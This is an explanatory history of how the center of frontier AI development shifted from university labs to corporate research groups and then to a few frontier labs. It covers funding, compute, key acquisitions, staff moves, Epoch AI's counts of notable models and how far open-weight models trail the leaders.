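# How the center of frontier AI development moved from universities to a few labs

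## What counts as frontier AI, and who built AI before 2012

Frontier AI is the usual name for the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as the GPT models behind OpenAI's ChatGPT, or Anthropic's Claude. "General-purpose" means that one model can write, program, answer questions about a photograph and do tasks it wasn't specifically trained for. A few companies now build nearly all the leading models. In the early 2010s, academic laboratories produced around 65% of the machine-learning models that were large for their time, according to Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues (2024) in *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*. Development has since moved first to research groups at big technology companies, then to labs whose main business is building the strongest general-purpose models.

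### Where the frontier lies

Writers do not agree on a definition of frontier AI. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) collects several: some writers go by capability relative to other models, some also consider risk, some go by the amount of computation behind a model, and some regard the phrase as hype. The companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in 2024 defined a frontier system as one that performs a wide variety of tasks and matches or exceeds the most advanced models. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) also sets no fixed threshold, and its boundary moves with technical progress and with the tools and permissions that people give a model. California's Senate Bill 53 (2025) does set one, defining a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10^26 operations. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power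 Jurisdictions* (2026) treats frontier AI as the most capable subset of general-purpose AI.

For a history, it works better to define a frontier model relative to its time, as a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability anyone has reached by that date. A fixed number is easier to enforce, but it goes out of date. Besiroglu and colleagues report that training runs have doubled in size about every six months since the early 2010s. At that pace, the leading run uses 64 times as much computation as the leading run three years earlier. Strictly, the term hardly applies before the late 2010s, because the best systems of 2012 could only recognize images or speech. For those years, it makes sense to compare the largest or most accurate systems in each field.

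### How training works, and why size pays

A model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training is the search for good values for them. *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (LeCun, Bottou and colleagues, 1998) described a training procedure for software that reads handwriting, and that procedure is still the core of the method. The developer gives the model an example, such as an image of a digit. A formula called the loss function turns the difference between the model's output and the right answer into a single number. The training program then works out whether a small increase or decrease in each parameter would reduce that number, adjusts all the parameters slightly in the better direction, and moves to the next example. For a language model, the example is a stretch of text and the right answer is the next word. The text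 needs no labeling, so developers can use as much as they can collect. A further stage, post-training, adapts the model to follow instructions and work through problems.

In practice, the error that matters is the error on examples that were not in the training data. LeCun and colleagues estimate that this exceeds the error on the training data by roughly k(h/P)^α, where P is the number of training examples, h is the model's capacity (loosely, how complicated a pattern it can fit), k is a constant and α is between 0.5 and 1. If α is 0.5, four times as much data halves the gap. Greater capacity lets the model fit its training data more closely, but it also widens the gap unless the data grows too. This is a reason to increase both at once, which is expensive. Each example requires arithmetic with every parameter, so a model with ten times the parameters and ten times the data needs something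 like a hundred times the computation.

Later experiments made this predictable enough for a company to budget around. When model size, data and computation rise together, a language model's loss falls along a smooth curve that holds across many orders of magnitude in training run size. Researchers call these regularities scaling laws. A developer can train a few small models, fit the curve, and estimate how well a far more expensive model will predict text before paying for it. Returns diminish, since each further step down the curve costs a multiple of the last one, and the curve doesn't predict which abilities will come with a lower loss. Developers can also improve models without a bigger initial run. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the gains of 2025 came increasingly from post-training and from letting models compute for longer before they answer.

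This favors whoever has chips, data and engineers, and Brookings' *What should be done about the growing influence of industry in AI* argues that companies have more of all three. Data looks like the weakest part of that argument, at least for language models. The paper's example is WhatsApp, whose users sent roughly 100 billion messages a day in 2020, but WhatsApp encrypts messages so that its owner cannot read them, and much of the text in language models comes from the public web, which universities can also download. The companies' advantage in chips and engineers looks stronger. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Besiroglu and colleagues add that a large run spreads the work over many chips and engineers have to step in when hardware fails, while PhD students in machine learning mostly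 work alone or in small teams. Many of the leading corporate groups also belong to cloud-computing companies, or have partnerships with them, and get their data centers free or at a discount. Some of the gap comes from what academics choose to study, though. They pursue a wider range of questions, many of which never needed a large cluster.

### Units: FLOP, H100-equivalents, open weights

A FLOP is a floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication of decimal numbers. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model, whereas FLOP per second measures a chip's speed. The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*.

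The H100, a processor from the American company Nvidia, is the common yardstick for chips. Stanford HAI (2024), the university's institute for human-centered AI, called it the best in its class at the time. Its peak speed is about 10^15 FLOP per second at the precision developers commonly use for training. Harvard announced a purchase of 384 H100s in 2023. Running constantly at peak speed, they would need more than eight years to perform 10^26 FLOP, and real clusters run well below peak. Because companies own many kinds of chip, analysts convert a mixed stock into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same combined peak speed. The conversion leaves out memory and the speed of the links between chips, which both matter a good deal in a large training run.

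An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Users of a closed model can reach it only through the developer's service or its partners. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts open weights as a benefit to researchers with few resources, who can study a large model without paying to train one. It also lists as drawbacks that a developer cannot recall the parameters after release and that users can more easily remove the safeguards. Openness is independent of capability, so a frontier model can be open or closed.

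### Two shifts

A corporate research group is a unit inside a large technology company that publishes on many topics alongside the company's main business. Google Brain in its early years and Facebook AI Research were both corporate research groups. A frontier lab is a company, or a division of one, whose main work is building frontier models: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. A research group divides its chips and people among many projects, most of which end in a paper, while a frontier lab puts a large part of them into one family of models and sells access to it.

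The first shift took the leading work from universities to corporate research groups. It sped up after 2012, when AlexNet, a neural network from the University of Toronto, won a prominent image-recognition contest. The second shift took the work from those groups to the frontier labs. Google DeepMind and Meta's lab are hard to classify because they have the purpose of frontier labs but belong to the same large companies that ran the research groups. Google formed its lab in 2023 by merging Google Brain with DeepMind, a London lab it already owned, so a Google researcher could go through the second shift without changing employers. Any statistic that sorts people or papers into "academia" and "industry" can therefore show the first shift but not the second.

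### Who did AI before 2012

Companies worked on AI alongside universities from the start. *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a National Research Council book that makes the case for government funding, still credits them with an early role. Claude Shannon of Bell Laboratories, AT&T's research arm, published two articles on chess-playing machines in 1950, and in 1953 he arranged for two young academics, John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky, to work with him there. The three of them and Nathaniel Rochester of IBM proposed the 1956 summer workshop at Dartmouth that launched AI as a field. The Rockefeller Foundation gave $7,500, mostly for the academics' summer salaries, and the companies paid their own employees. IBM then lost interest, and an internal report from about 1960 argued strongly against broad support for AI.

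Military money sustained the field. The Air Force paid for nearly all of Logic Theorist, the theorem-proving program that Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and J. C. Shaw had working by 1956. In 1962 the Pentagon's research agency, ARPA (later DARPA), opened an office for information processing, and from the 1960s through the 1990s the agency supplied most of the American support for AI. According to the National Research Council, the federal government provided the vast majority of university research money in computing. DARPA's money went mainly to MIT, Carnegie Tech (now Carnegie Mellon), Stanford and the Stanford Research Institute, and for the first ten to fifteen years the researchers there could largely ignore applications. At MIT, about a third of the $2.3 million annual budget of one large computing project went to AI, with few specific objectives attached. Academic AI in this period was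 therefore also concentrated in a few American institutions, which depended on one military funder.

That freedom did not last. In 1969 Congress restricted the Defense Department to basic research with a clear military use, and in 1983 DARPA announced the Strategic Computing Program, which was planned to cost $1 billion over ten years. Some 60% of its funds went to industry, and more than 20 of its 30 prime contractors in software and AI were established defense firms. So companies were receiving a good part of the public money for AI well before anyone spoke of a brain drain. Including this program, federal spending on AI research rose from $106 million in 1984 to $274 million in 1988, and the applied share grew from 58% to 69%.

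Speech recognition is the best example of how the sectors mixed. DARPA funded a program from 1971 at $3 million a year, and Carnegie Mellon produced the system that came closest to its goals. DARPA dropped the follow-on program after a quarrel over how to score the tests, but IBM continued its own speech research. Frederick Jelinek ran IBM's speech group from 1972 to 1993 and, with colleagues, pioneered the statistical methods that later recognizers used, according to a faculty page at Johns Hopkins University, where Jelinek went afterwards. Michael Riley, a fellow researcher, gives the IBM team similar credit in Google Research's *Remembering Fred Jelinek*, though tributes tend to be generous. Jelinek was especially interested in language modeling, which means predicting the next words from the preceding ones. Developers now train large language models on the same task. James and Janet Baker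 moved in the opposite direction, from university to industry. They earned doctorates at Carnegie Mellon in 1975, worked at IBM, and then started their own company, Dragon Systems, in 1982.

Neural networks were also developed in companies. Yann LeCun developed the convolutional network, for years the standard design for image recognition, at Bell Labs (Facebook AI, *Turing Award presented to Yann LeCun, Geoffrey Hinton, and Yoshua Bengio*). The 1998 handwriting paper came from AT&T, and the system it describes was already reading millions of bank checks. LeCun later became a professor at New York University. According to *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026), he then stepped back from full-time academic life to become the first director of Facebook's AI lab, so in his case the first shift looks more like a return to corporate research.

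### What "center" can mean

Eastwood, in *Study: Industry now dominates AI research*, an article for MIT's Sloan School of Management, reports that academia and industry split AI research "fairly evenly" until the early 2000s. The article summarizes work by Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson, but gives no measure for the even split. Brookings, drawing on the same research, describes only "a typical division of labor" lasting decades, which is a weaker claim. Whether the split was even depends on whether the center of a field is the place that employs the researchers, produces the ideas, or builds the strongest systems.

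The claim holds up fairly well on employment. Akcigit and colleagues matched 42,000 AI researchers to US Census Bureau job records and found 48% of them in industry in 2001 and 68% in 2019. "Industry" here covers every employer outside higher education, and researchers are counted from their first paper if most of their papers are in AI. The 48% therefore includes people who published twice as students and then went to write software for a bank. Companies' share of the research work was probably lower, but we can't tell from these data how much lower.

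The same data give different answers about who produced the ideas, depending on whether one counts papers or patents. Industry produced 27% of AI papers at the start of the period and 32% at the end, so universities led throughout by that measure. Industry's share of AI patents rose from 86% to 95%. Companies had long led in patents, and IBM had the most from 1976 to 1997, with 297, ahead of Hitachi with 192. Papers are the better guide to open science, and patents to what firms expect to sell. Neither count reflects importance, so the 2017 paper in which Google researchers introduced the transformer, the design ChatGPT is based on, counts the same as any other paper.

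Academics led in building the strongest systems of the early 2010s if strength is measured by training compute, as it is in the 65% figure from Besiroglu and colleagues. Commercial use gives a different ranking, since companies made the check readers and dictation programs of the 1990s. Universities later lost the most ground in compute, while their share of papers has hardly changed.

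## How the leading work changed hands, 2012 to 2026

### Toronto, Google and Facebook

Alex Krizhevsky, a graduate student at Toronto, built AlexNet with fellow student Ilya Sutskever and their supervisor, Geoffrey Hinton. They trained it on 1.2 million photographs from ImageNet, a labeled collection that other academics had assembled, and entered it in the 2012 contest to sort such photographs into 1,000 categories. Entrants could make five guesses per picture, and AlexNet's five missed the right label for 15.3% of the test pictures, against 26.2% for the runner-up. The team got that result by averaging the output of seven networks, but a single one missed only about 18% and would still have won easily.

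Krizhevsky trained the network on two Nvidia GTX 580s, graphics cards made for computer games. The network had 60 million parameters and needed more than the 3 gigabytes of memory on one card, so he split it across both, and training took five to six days. In their paper, the three wrote that memory and how long they were willing to wait had limited the network's size, and that they expected faster chips and bigger datasets to improve the results. If they were right, the next gains would go to whoever could buy more hardware, and Google could buy much more than the University of Toronto.

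Hinton and the two students had already formed a company, DNNresearch, with no other staff. In December 2012, during the field's main annual conference, Hinton auctioned it. According to a blog post by the manufacturer 3M, written years later, Baidu, Google, Microsoft and DeepMind bid, and Google won with $44 million, or almost $15 million per person. Google published no price, but The New Yorker's *Why the Godfather of A.I. Fears What He's Built* gives the same figure.

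The researchers gave up little under the terms. The University of Toronto's *U of T neural networks start-up acquired by Google* (2013) reported that Hinton would divide the year between Toronto and Google, and that Google would support his graduate students while preserving their academic freedom. In The Varsity's *Google acquires U of T start-up* (2013), Hinton described the team as free "to publish whenever and whatever we like". Facebook made LeCun a similar offer nine months later, and *Facebook joins NYU in artificial intelligence lab* (2013) reported that he kept a part-time professorship while directing its new lab. Academics could therefore join a corporate research group and work much as before, with better computers, which probably helps explain why the first shift met so little resistance.

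Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 without disclosing the price. *Google buys artificial intelligence firm DeepMind* (2014) cited reports of $400 million to $500 million, while City A.M.'s *Google snaps up London start up in £400m deal* put it at £400 million, about $660 million at the time. Braun (2014), a machine-learning blogger, grouped the deal with DNNresearch, LeCun's appointment and a new Amazon lab that was attracting senior researchers. DeepMind, though, was an independent company that sold because it needed money. Peter Thiel, an early investor, had stopped putting in more money by late 2012, according to a *Book review* of *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind. Facebook offered a higher price, but Demis Hassabis, who ran DeepMind, chose Google mainly because it could credibly promise enough computing power, and because Mark Zuckerberg did not seem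 to see AI as more important than virtual reality or 3D printing.

### OpenAI and the transformer

The sale of DeepMind led fairly directly to OpenAI. Elon Musk, a DeepMind investor, also tried to buy the company, and in Mallaby's telling was still bitter a year after losing to Google. Musk and the investor Reid Hoffman attended a meeting of DeepMind's safety board, heard its plans, and then backed a competitor, which Hassabis regarded as a double-cross. Mallaby interviewed Hassabis, so the account may lean toward DeepMind's side, but the order of events is not in dispute.

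OpenAI launched in December 2015 as a nonprofit. Its backers pledged $1 billion, and it promised to make its advances public, Higginbotham (2015) reported in *Elon Musk, Amazon Create Artificial Intelligence Research Center*. The backers included Musk, Hoffman, Thiel and Sam Altman, who later became OpenAI's chief executive. OpenAI hired Sutskever, one of its first researchers, away from Google, according to MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015). At this stage it resembled a corporate research group, but without a parent company or a product. It published on many topics, including robots and video games.

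The 2017 transformer paper had eight authors, all working at Google. The design turned out to suit very large models, yet it was cheap to develop by later standards. The larger model in the paper trained for three and a half days on eight Nvidia chips, which a well-equipped university lab could have managed. Because Google let the team describe the design in full, competitors could build on it without hiring any of them. OpenAI, for example, published its first transformer language model, GPT, in 2018, before any of the eight had joined it. By the end of 2023 all eight had left Google.

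| Author of the transformer paper | After the paper |
|---|---|
| Illia Polosukhin | Left in 2017 and co-founded NEAR, later a blockchain company |
| Aidan Gomez | Co-founded Cohere, which sells language models to businesses, in 2019 |
| Łukasz Kaiser | Joined OpenAI in 2021 |
| Jakob Uszkoreit | Co-founded Inceptive, which designs RNA medicines, in 2021 |
| Ashish Vaswani | Co-founded Adept, then Essential AI |
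| Niki Parmar | Co-founded Adept and Essential AI with Vaswani, then joined Anthropic |
| Noam Shazeer | Co-founded Character.AI in 2021, returned to Google in 2024, joined OpenAI in 2026 |
| Llion Jones | Co-founded Sakana AI in Tokyo in 2023 |

OpenAI then made its models much bigger, going from 1.5 billion parameters in GPT-2 in 2019 to 175 billion in GPT-3 in 2020. Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, nearly 200,000 times what AlexNet's two cards could have done in six days at full speed. Microsoft, by then OpenAI's main investor, supplied the cluster. GPT-3 could write passable essays and simple programs from a short instruction, which persuaded many researchers that size was worth paying for.

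In 2021 a group of OpenAI staff founded Anthropic, reportedly because they thought OpenAI was scaling its technology quickly without sufficient safeguards (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic*). The founders included Dario Amodei, who had led research at OpenAI; Tom Brown, the first author of the GPT-3 paper; and Jared Kaplan, the first author of a 2020 paper on scaling laws. They took with them much of the experience of building GPT-3, the largest language model of its day.

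Meanwhile, Google researchers, including Shazeer, developed a chatbot called Meena in 2020. It outscored comparable systems, but Google worried about the risks and did not release it. Shazeer left over the decision and co-founded Character.AI in 2021, according to *Transformer论文作者Noam Shazeer宣布加入OpenAI* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site 虎嗅网. Users downloaded Character.AI's app more than 1.7 million times in its first week. The company struggled with the cost of running its models and with pressure over unsafe content, and in August 2024 Google brought Shazeer back in a deal worth about $2.7 billion.

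### After ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Google changed course within months. According to *Book review*, OpenAI had hurried the release because of a false rumor that Anthropic was about to put out a similar chatbot. Mallaby thinks the incentives for gradual release "crumbled" once the public had taken to ChatGPT. In April 2023 Hassabis told Mallaby "This is wartime" and said OpenAI and Microsoft had parked tanks on the lawn. That month Google merged Google Brain with DeepMind and put Hassabis in charge of the combined unit and its main project, a family of models named Gemini. Jeff Dean, the senior Google engineer to whom DeepMind had reported in 2014, became chief scientist.

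Meta, as Facebook now called itself, took longer. Its research group kept publishing widely, and from 2023 the company released open-weight language models called Llama. When the fourth version disappointed users in 2025, Zuckerberg set up Meta Superintelligence Labs and tried to hire its staff from competitors. The Information described this as a "mad-dash effort" to catch up with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The old research group became one part of the new division, and Meta no longer treated the group's work as the way to the best models. Meta cut about 600 jobs across its AI units that October, and LeCun left soon afterwards to start a company.

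Musk founded another lab, xAI, in 2023, and his rocket company, SpaceX, absorbed it early in 2026. He had often said he feared that a big corporation would control AI. *Book review* points out that this is odd to read now that his own AI company belongs to a trillion-dollar conglomerate.

In June 2026 Google lost two of its best-known researchers within days. Shazeer, by then co-lead of Gemini, left for OpenAI. Altman replied that he had wanted to work with Shazeer since OpenAI's beginnings and that it "only took 10 years" (Moyo, 2026, *OpenAI hires Google AI chief Noam Shazeer*). The next day John Jumper announced that he was moving to Anthropic (Constantin, 2026, *Nobel laureate John Jumper is leaving Google DeepMind for Anthropic*). Jumper had led the work on AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and shared a Nobel Prize with Hassabis for it in 2024. A reader's comment in 新智元's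 *诺贝尔奖得主成Anthropic新员工* (2026) suggests that Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, had already gone to Anthropic.

Google reorganized again in August. Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind to become its chairman and the chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Koray Kavukcuoglu took over daily operations and Gemini, reporting to Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Dean left the same day, after 27 years, to co-found Discovery Loop, a company that aims to automate research, taking three well-known colleagues with him. Gemini 3.5 Pro was by then months behind its June launch target, according to Nolan's *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (2026). One commentator in The Week's *Google* (2026) read the changes as a turn toward selling AI and away from long-shot science. If so, the second shift was still under way inside Google,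 which was separating its scientists from the people building its main model.

### Why the newcomers got ahead

The second shift is hard to explain in Google's case. Google had invented the transformer, made its own AI chips and employed far more researchers than OpenAI, yet OpenAI, a much smaller company, led the field from 2020 and reached the public first. People who write about this history usually give one or more of four reasons: the new labs concentrated on a single scaled-up system, the established companies were too cautious to release what they had, key staff left those companies, and cloud companies lent the new labs chips.

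Concentration explains the years around GPT-3 well. By Mallaby's account, DeepMind fell behind because it underestimated scaling laws in about 2019. Hassabis and colleagues dismissed OpenAI's work as brute-force engineering, while Sutskever liked OpenAI because it respected engineers. Concentration explains 2022 less well. DeepMind had finished Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, by the end of 2021. Google's other researchers followed in April 2022 with PaLM, which had 540 billion parameters and took about eight times as much training compute as GPT-3. Google had learned to scale by then, but in two separate groups. Four months after PaLM, OpenAI finished training GPT-4, which the research institute Epoch AI estimates took roughly eight times as much compute as PaLM.

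Putting everything into one system did not guarantee success either. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, started Inflection AI in 2022 to build a single family of chatbots and raised $1.3 billion the next year. In March 2024 Microsoft hired Suleyman and most of the staff. Anyone who judges the strategy only by OpenAI and Anthropic will overrate it, because that leaves out the labs that tried it and dropped out.

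Caution explains only why the public first used a strong chatbot from OpenAI when Google had the means to offer one. Google had the chatbot Meena in 2020 and the language model PaLM in 2022, and ChatGPT ran on a descendant of GPT-3. Google also had a reputation and a search business to protect, which OpenAI did not. But incumbents were not always more cautious than new labs. Anthropic, a new lab, had built a chatbot and was holding it back when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Meta, an incumbent, opened a chatbot called BlenderBot 3 to the American public in August 2022. It had as many parameters as GPT-3 but made little impression. Two weeks before ChatGPT, Meta also put a model for scientific writing online, then withdrew it within three days after critics showed that it made things up. The quality of the product mattered as well as an early release. OpenAI had trained its model on people's judgments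 of its answers, and users found the result far more helpful.

Departures mattered most for Anthropic, whose founders had built GPT-3 and within about two years had a model close to OpenAI's. Departures from Google explain less of OpenAI's rise than the list of transformer authors suggests, because OpenAI got the design from a published paper. Sutskever's move from Google is the important exception. None of the companies founded by the eight transformer authors is now a frontier lab. Character.AI had Shazeer, a popular app and $150 million from investors, but could not keep up with the cost of running its models. Many researchers left Google, but they produced a frontier lab only where they also had a great deal of computing power.

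Using other companies' chips let the newcomers compete. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on Microsoft's machines, and Anthropic later used Google's and Amazon's, so neither had to build data centers before it had revenue. In 2014 Hassabis had seen no good way to get enough computing power without selling DeepMind. He later regretted the loss of independence, and he and Suleyman got Hoffman to pledge $1 billion toward leaving Google, according to Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026). Their lawyers and bankers spent three years on the attempt without success. Access to chips doesn't explain why Google fell behind, because it had plenty of its own. xAI took a different route from OpenAI and Anthropic, building a very large cluster in Memphis within two years of its founding.

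Google's recovery helps somewhat in choosing between these explanations. By the end of 2025 Gemini had improved so much that OpenAI entered what Axios calls a "code red", and by August 2026 it had more than 950 million monthly users, according to the Free Press Journal's *Alphabet's AI Leadership Overhaul* (2026). Google had dropped most of its caution in early 2023 and already had a large model, so it should have caught up quickly if caution had been the main problem. It took nearly three years, which suggests that OpenAI had a real lead in building models by then. During those years Google moved its best people and chips onto one family of models, as OpenAI had done, and it could pay for this from its own profits. This fits concentration as the main explanation, with chips as a requirement for both companies.

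The importance of individual staff is harder to judge from the same record. Shazeer returned to Google in August 2024, about a year before Gemini reached the front, and Gemini 3.5 Pro was delayed in the summer that he left. Both facts are consistent with a large personal contribution. But Google was due to launch that model in the month he resigned, so it may already have been running late. Google has since released Gemini 4, which is among the strongest public models, but that doesn't settle the matter either, because Shazeer had probably helped to plan it. A company with the chips and a large team can lose a leader or two and stay near the front, at least for six months.

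### Motives, and how typical the famous cases are

The sequence of events is well established, because companies announced the purchases, mergers and appointments on the day and reporters covered them within hours. Motives are less certain, because people who leave a company usually have good reasons to be polite about it. In his public farewell, Shazeer called the decision difficult and praised the team at Google, but gave no reason for leaving. 虎嗅网's *AI传奇诺姆·沙泽尔离开谷歌加入OpenAI，曾为Transformer作者和Gemini负责人* (2026) blames slow approvals in both 2021 and 2026, along with a dispute in which Google deleted some of his internal posts. The fate of Meena supports this explanation for 2021, but for 2026 it is a journalist's inference, though a reasonable one.

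Dean's departure has at least two explanations. Dean told the *New York Times*, as Nolan reported, that outside a public company the team could make choices that weren't purely in the company's financial interest. The newspaper's own reporter, in the extract that The Week printed, pointed to venture money and the chance to run a company. Both may be true. Alphabet is a founding investor in Discovery Loop and will supply its computing power, so Dean will still have access to Google's chips. The company presented Hassabis's change of role as a move toward science and long-term strategy, while people close to DeepMind suspected a falling-out at the top.

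It is also hard to know how typical the famous moves are, because reporters cover a Nobel laureate who resigns but not the several thousand colleagues who stay. The investment firm SignalFire tried to count more broadly in 2025. Nolan reported its finding that engineers at OpenAI were eight times as likely to leave for Anthropic as Anthropic engineers were to leave for OpenAI, and that the ratio for DeepMind was almost 11 to 1. Anthropic's fast growth could explain at least some of this imbalance, since a fast-growing company takes in more people than it loses even if nobody particularly prefers it. Retention rates were closer together, with Anthropic keeping 80% of the employees it had hired over the previous two years, DeepMind 78%, OpenAI 67% and Meta 64%.

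DeepMind may have kept its people partly by contract. It reportedly barred some researchers from joining a competitor for six to twelve months after they left, on full pay, terms very different from those Hinton described in 2013. The SignalFire figures predate the departures of 2026, and they cover engineers and recent hires rather than the senior scientists in the headlines. Still, in 2025 DeepMind was keeping its new staff almost as well as the company that was supposedly hiring its people away.

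## Who builds the notable models, and how far behind the others are

Most writers rely on Epoch AI's database to count the important models each kind of institution builds. Epoch's rules for choosing models partly determine how large the companies' share looks.

### How Epoch AI chooses its models

In June 2026 the database held 3,545 machine-learning models, according to Epoch AI's *Inclusion*, a page that sets out the rules. Epoch AI marks about 30% of its entries as notable, and statistics on who builds AI usually cover only those. A model is notable if it passes any one of these tests:

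- its paper has more than 5,000 citations;
- it has more than a million monthly users;
- it was the best model of its time at a task of genuine interest, normally on a recognized benchmark (a standard test for comparing models);
- its training cost more than $1 million in 2023 dollars, or 1% of the cost of the most expensive model so far, whichever is greater;
- it mattered historically, or Epoch AI's staff judge it equally notable for some other reason.

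Most of these tests are easier for a company to pass. Few university projects have a million monthly users. Leading systems cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, so the 1% rule now requires several million, which hardly any academic group can spend on one model. Academics do write highly cited papers, but a paper from 2025 will rarely have 5,000 citations by early 2026. (Epoch AI's FAQ still gives the figure as 1,000, which would also be hard to reach in a year.) In practice, a new university model gets onto the list by setting a record. Epoch AI left out a paper on how skill at board games grows with computation because its models were small and it didn't try to set a record. Much good academic work also uses small models and doesn't try to set records.

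The way the staff search for models adds to the tilt, because they follow the news and the main labs' releases. They add a model as prominent as GPT-4 within days, while a less prominent one can wait months, so counts for the latest year favor well-known companies. For the early years, the bias probably runs the other way. The database has only 215 models from before 2010, mostly ones that textbooks and reviews mention, and a company that built a good model without publicizing it would not appear. Both biases make the move from universities to companies look somewhat steeper than it was.

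### The count for 2025

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* lists 95 notable models for 2025, slightly fewer than for 2024, based on the database as of February 12, 2026. Companies alone built 87 of them (92%), and universities alone built one. Companies and universities built five together, and other kinds of organizations built two. The university count will probably rise as the staff add late entries and citations build up, but even a tenfold rise would leave companies with a majority.

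OpenAI released 19 of the 95 notable models, Google 12, and Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud company, 11. Together they released 42, or 44%. Adding Anthropic and xAI brings the share to 57%.

These shares reflect how often a company releases models, which is only loosely related to how good the models are. OpenAI released GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 within about four months, while another company might have saved the same improvements for one release. A count also gives equal weight to models of very different sizes. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model, and xAI's Grok 4 both came out in 2025 and would each count once, though Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took about 900 times as much training compute. Alibaba had 11 notable models and Anthropic had seven, but Alibaba wasn't ahead on Epoch AI's own measure of capability.

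| Developer | Notable models in 2025 | Notable models, 2014–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 19 | 59 |
| Google | 12 | 191 |
| Alibaba | 11 | 25 |
| Anthropic | 7 | 13 |
| Meta | 3 | 86 |
| Microsoft | not among the 20 developers listed | 42 |

The figures for individual developers also show the second shift. Google, Meta and Microsoft built up their large totals mostly in years when their research groups published on many subjects. Meta had three notable models in 2025 and Microsoft does not appear for that year, while Anthropic released more than half of its total in 2025. The list counts all of DeepMind's models as Google's, so it can't show the change inside Google.

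American institutions contributed to 50 of the notable models, Chinese ones to 30, South Korean ones to five and European ones to two.

### The fall in the academic share

Besiroglu and colleagues used an earlier version of the same data, with 650 notable models, and a citation test that treats old and new papers more evenly. Instead of reaching a fixed number of citations, a paper had to be in the top 10% among AI papers from its own period. They classed a model as "large-scale" if it was in the top quarter by training compute among models of the same time. A model trained on two gaming cards could be large-scale in 2012, while one trained with a thousand times as much compute might not be ten years later.

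The academic share of these large models fell from 65% in the early 2010s to about 10% in the early 2020s. Company-only teams have trained most of them since 2017, including about 81% in 2022. Collaborations between academia and industry account for about 20% of large models since 2012, up from single digits in the early 2000s. Besiroglu and colleagues suggest that these projects gave academics a route into companies. Large models are only a quarter of each year's notable models, so the figure for any single year is uncertain, but the fall from 65% to 10% is too large for small samples to explain. The 81% covers only large models, so it isn't comparable with the 92% for 2025, which covers all notable models.

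The gap was widest for models that learn from unlabeled data, as language models do. Companies alone produced 16 of the 23 models with more than a billion parameters released in 2022, and universities alone produced one. The largest such model from an academically led team was ProtT5-XXL, a protein sequence model. Its developers had access to supercomputers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, but training it still took less than 1% of the compute used for the largest company model.

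China was a partial exception. Chinese research organizations had built a good part of the large models developed outside industry, which Besiroglu and colleagues attributed to government-sponsored labs such as the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. These labs supplied money and chips on a scale unavailable to academics elsewhere. This pattern partly persists in the 2025 list, where Tsinghua University has four notable models, more than any other university. But Tsinghua shares credit for some models with Z.ai, a company its researchers founded in 2019, and the strongest Chinese models now come from the companies Z.ai, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba. China seems to have gone through the first shift a few years late and partly through start-ups.

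### How many months behind

Analysts usually measure how far other developers trail the leading labs as a lag, the time between a leading model reaching some level of performance and a follower matching it. The two groups of followers people ask about most, Chinese models and open-weight models, now largely overlap. Lambert (2026), in *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, observed that all the open-weight models under discussion in the previous twelve months had come from China, whereas earlier they had almost always been Meta's Llamas.

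Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best models overall between January 1 and May 28, 2026. It combines scores from many benchmarks into a single number, on which GPT-5 scored 150 and GPT-5.5, eight months later, 158. For each day in that period, it found the most recent date when the best model overall was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. This standard is lenient, because Epoch AI recalculated the uncertain scores many times from resampled benchmark results and counted the open-weight model as level if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the trials. If the open-weight model must have the higher score, the lag is six months. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, for example, scored 151.6 in April 2026, below the 153.5 that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored five months before.

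*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the most recent estimate of the gap, dated December 3, 2026, using an index from the firm Artificial Analysis. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the index with a score of 368. The best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

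Kimi's lag had been only 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on November 4. A lag grows by a day for every day without a new release, so its size depends a good deal on when it is measured. Lambert notes that every four to six months a new open-weight model sets off talk that the gap has never been smaller. This talk comes in the week of the release, when the gap is at its smallest.

The choice of test affects the measured gap even more. DeepSeek published results in April 2026 that put its V4 Pro model about level with two-month-old American models. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, ran its own tests and estimated that the model was about eight months behind. CAISI fixed its set of nine tests before seeing any results, and two of them were not public, so no developer could have trained for those two. On the public mathematics and science tests,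 DeepSeek V4 Pro did nearly as well as GPT-5.5. On a private test of translating software between programming languages, it scored 44% to GPT-5.5's 78%. On abstract puzzles from a set that few outsiders had seen, it scored 46% to GPT-5.5's 79%.

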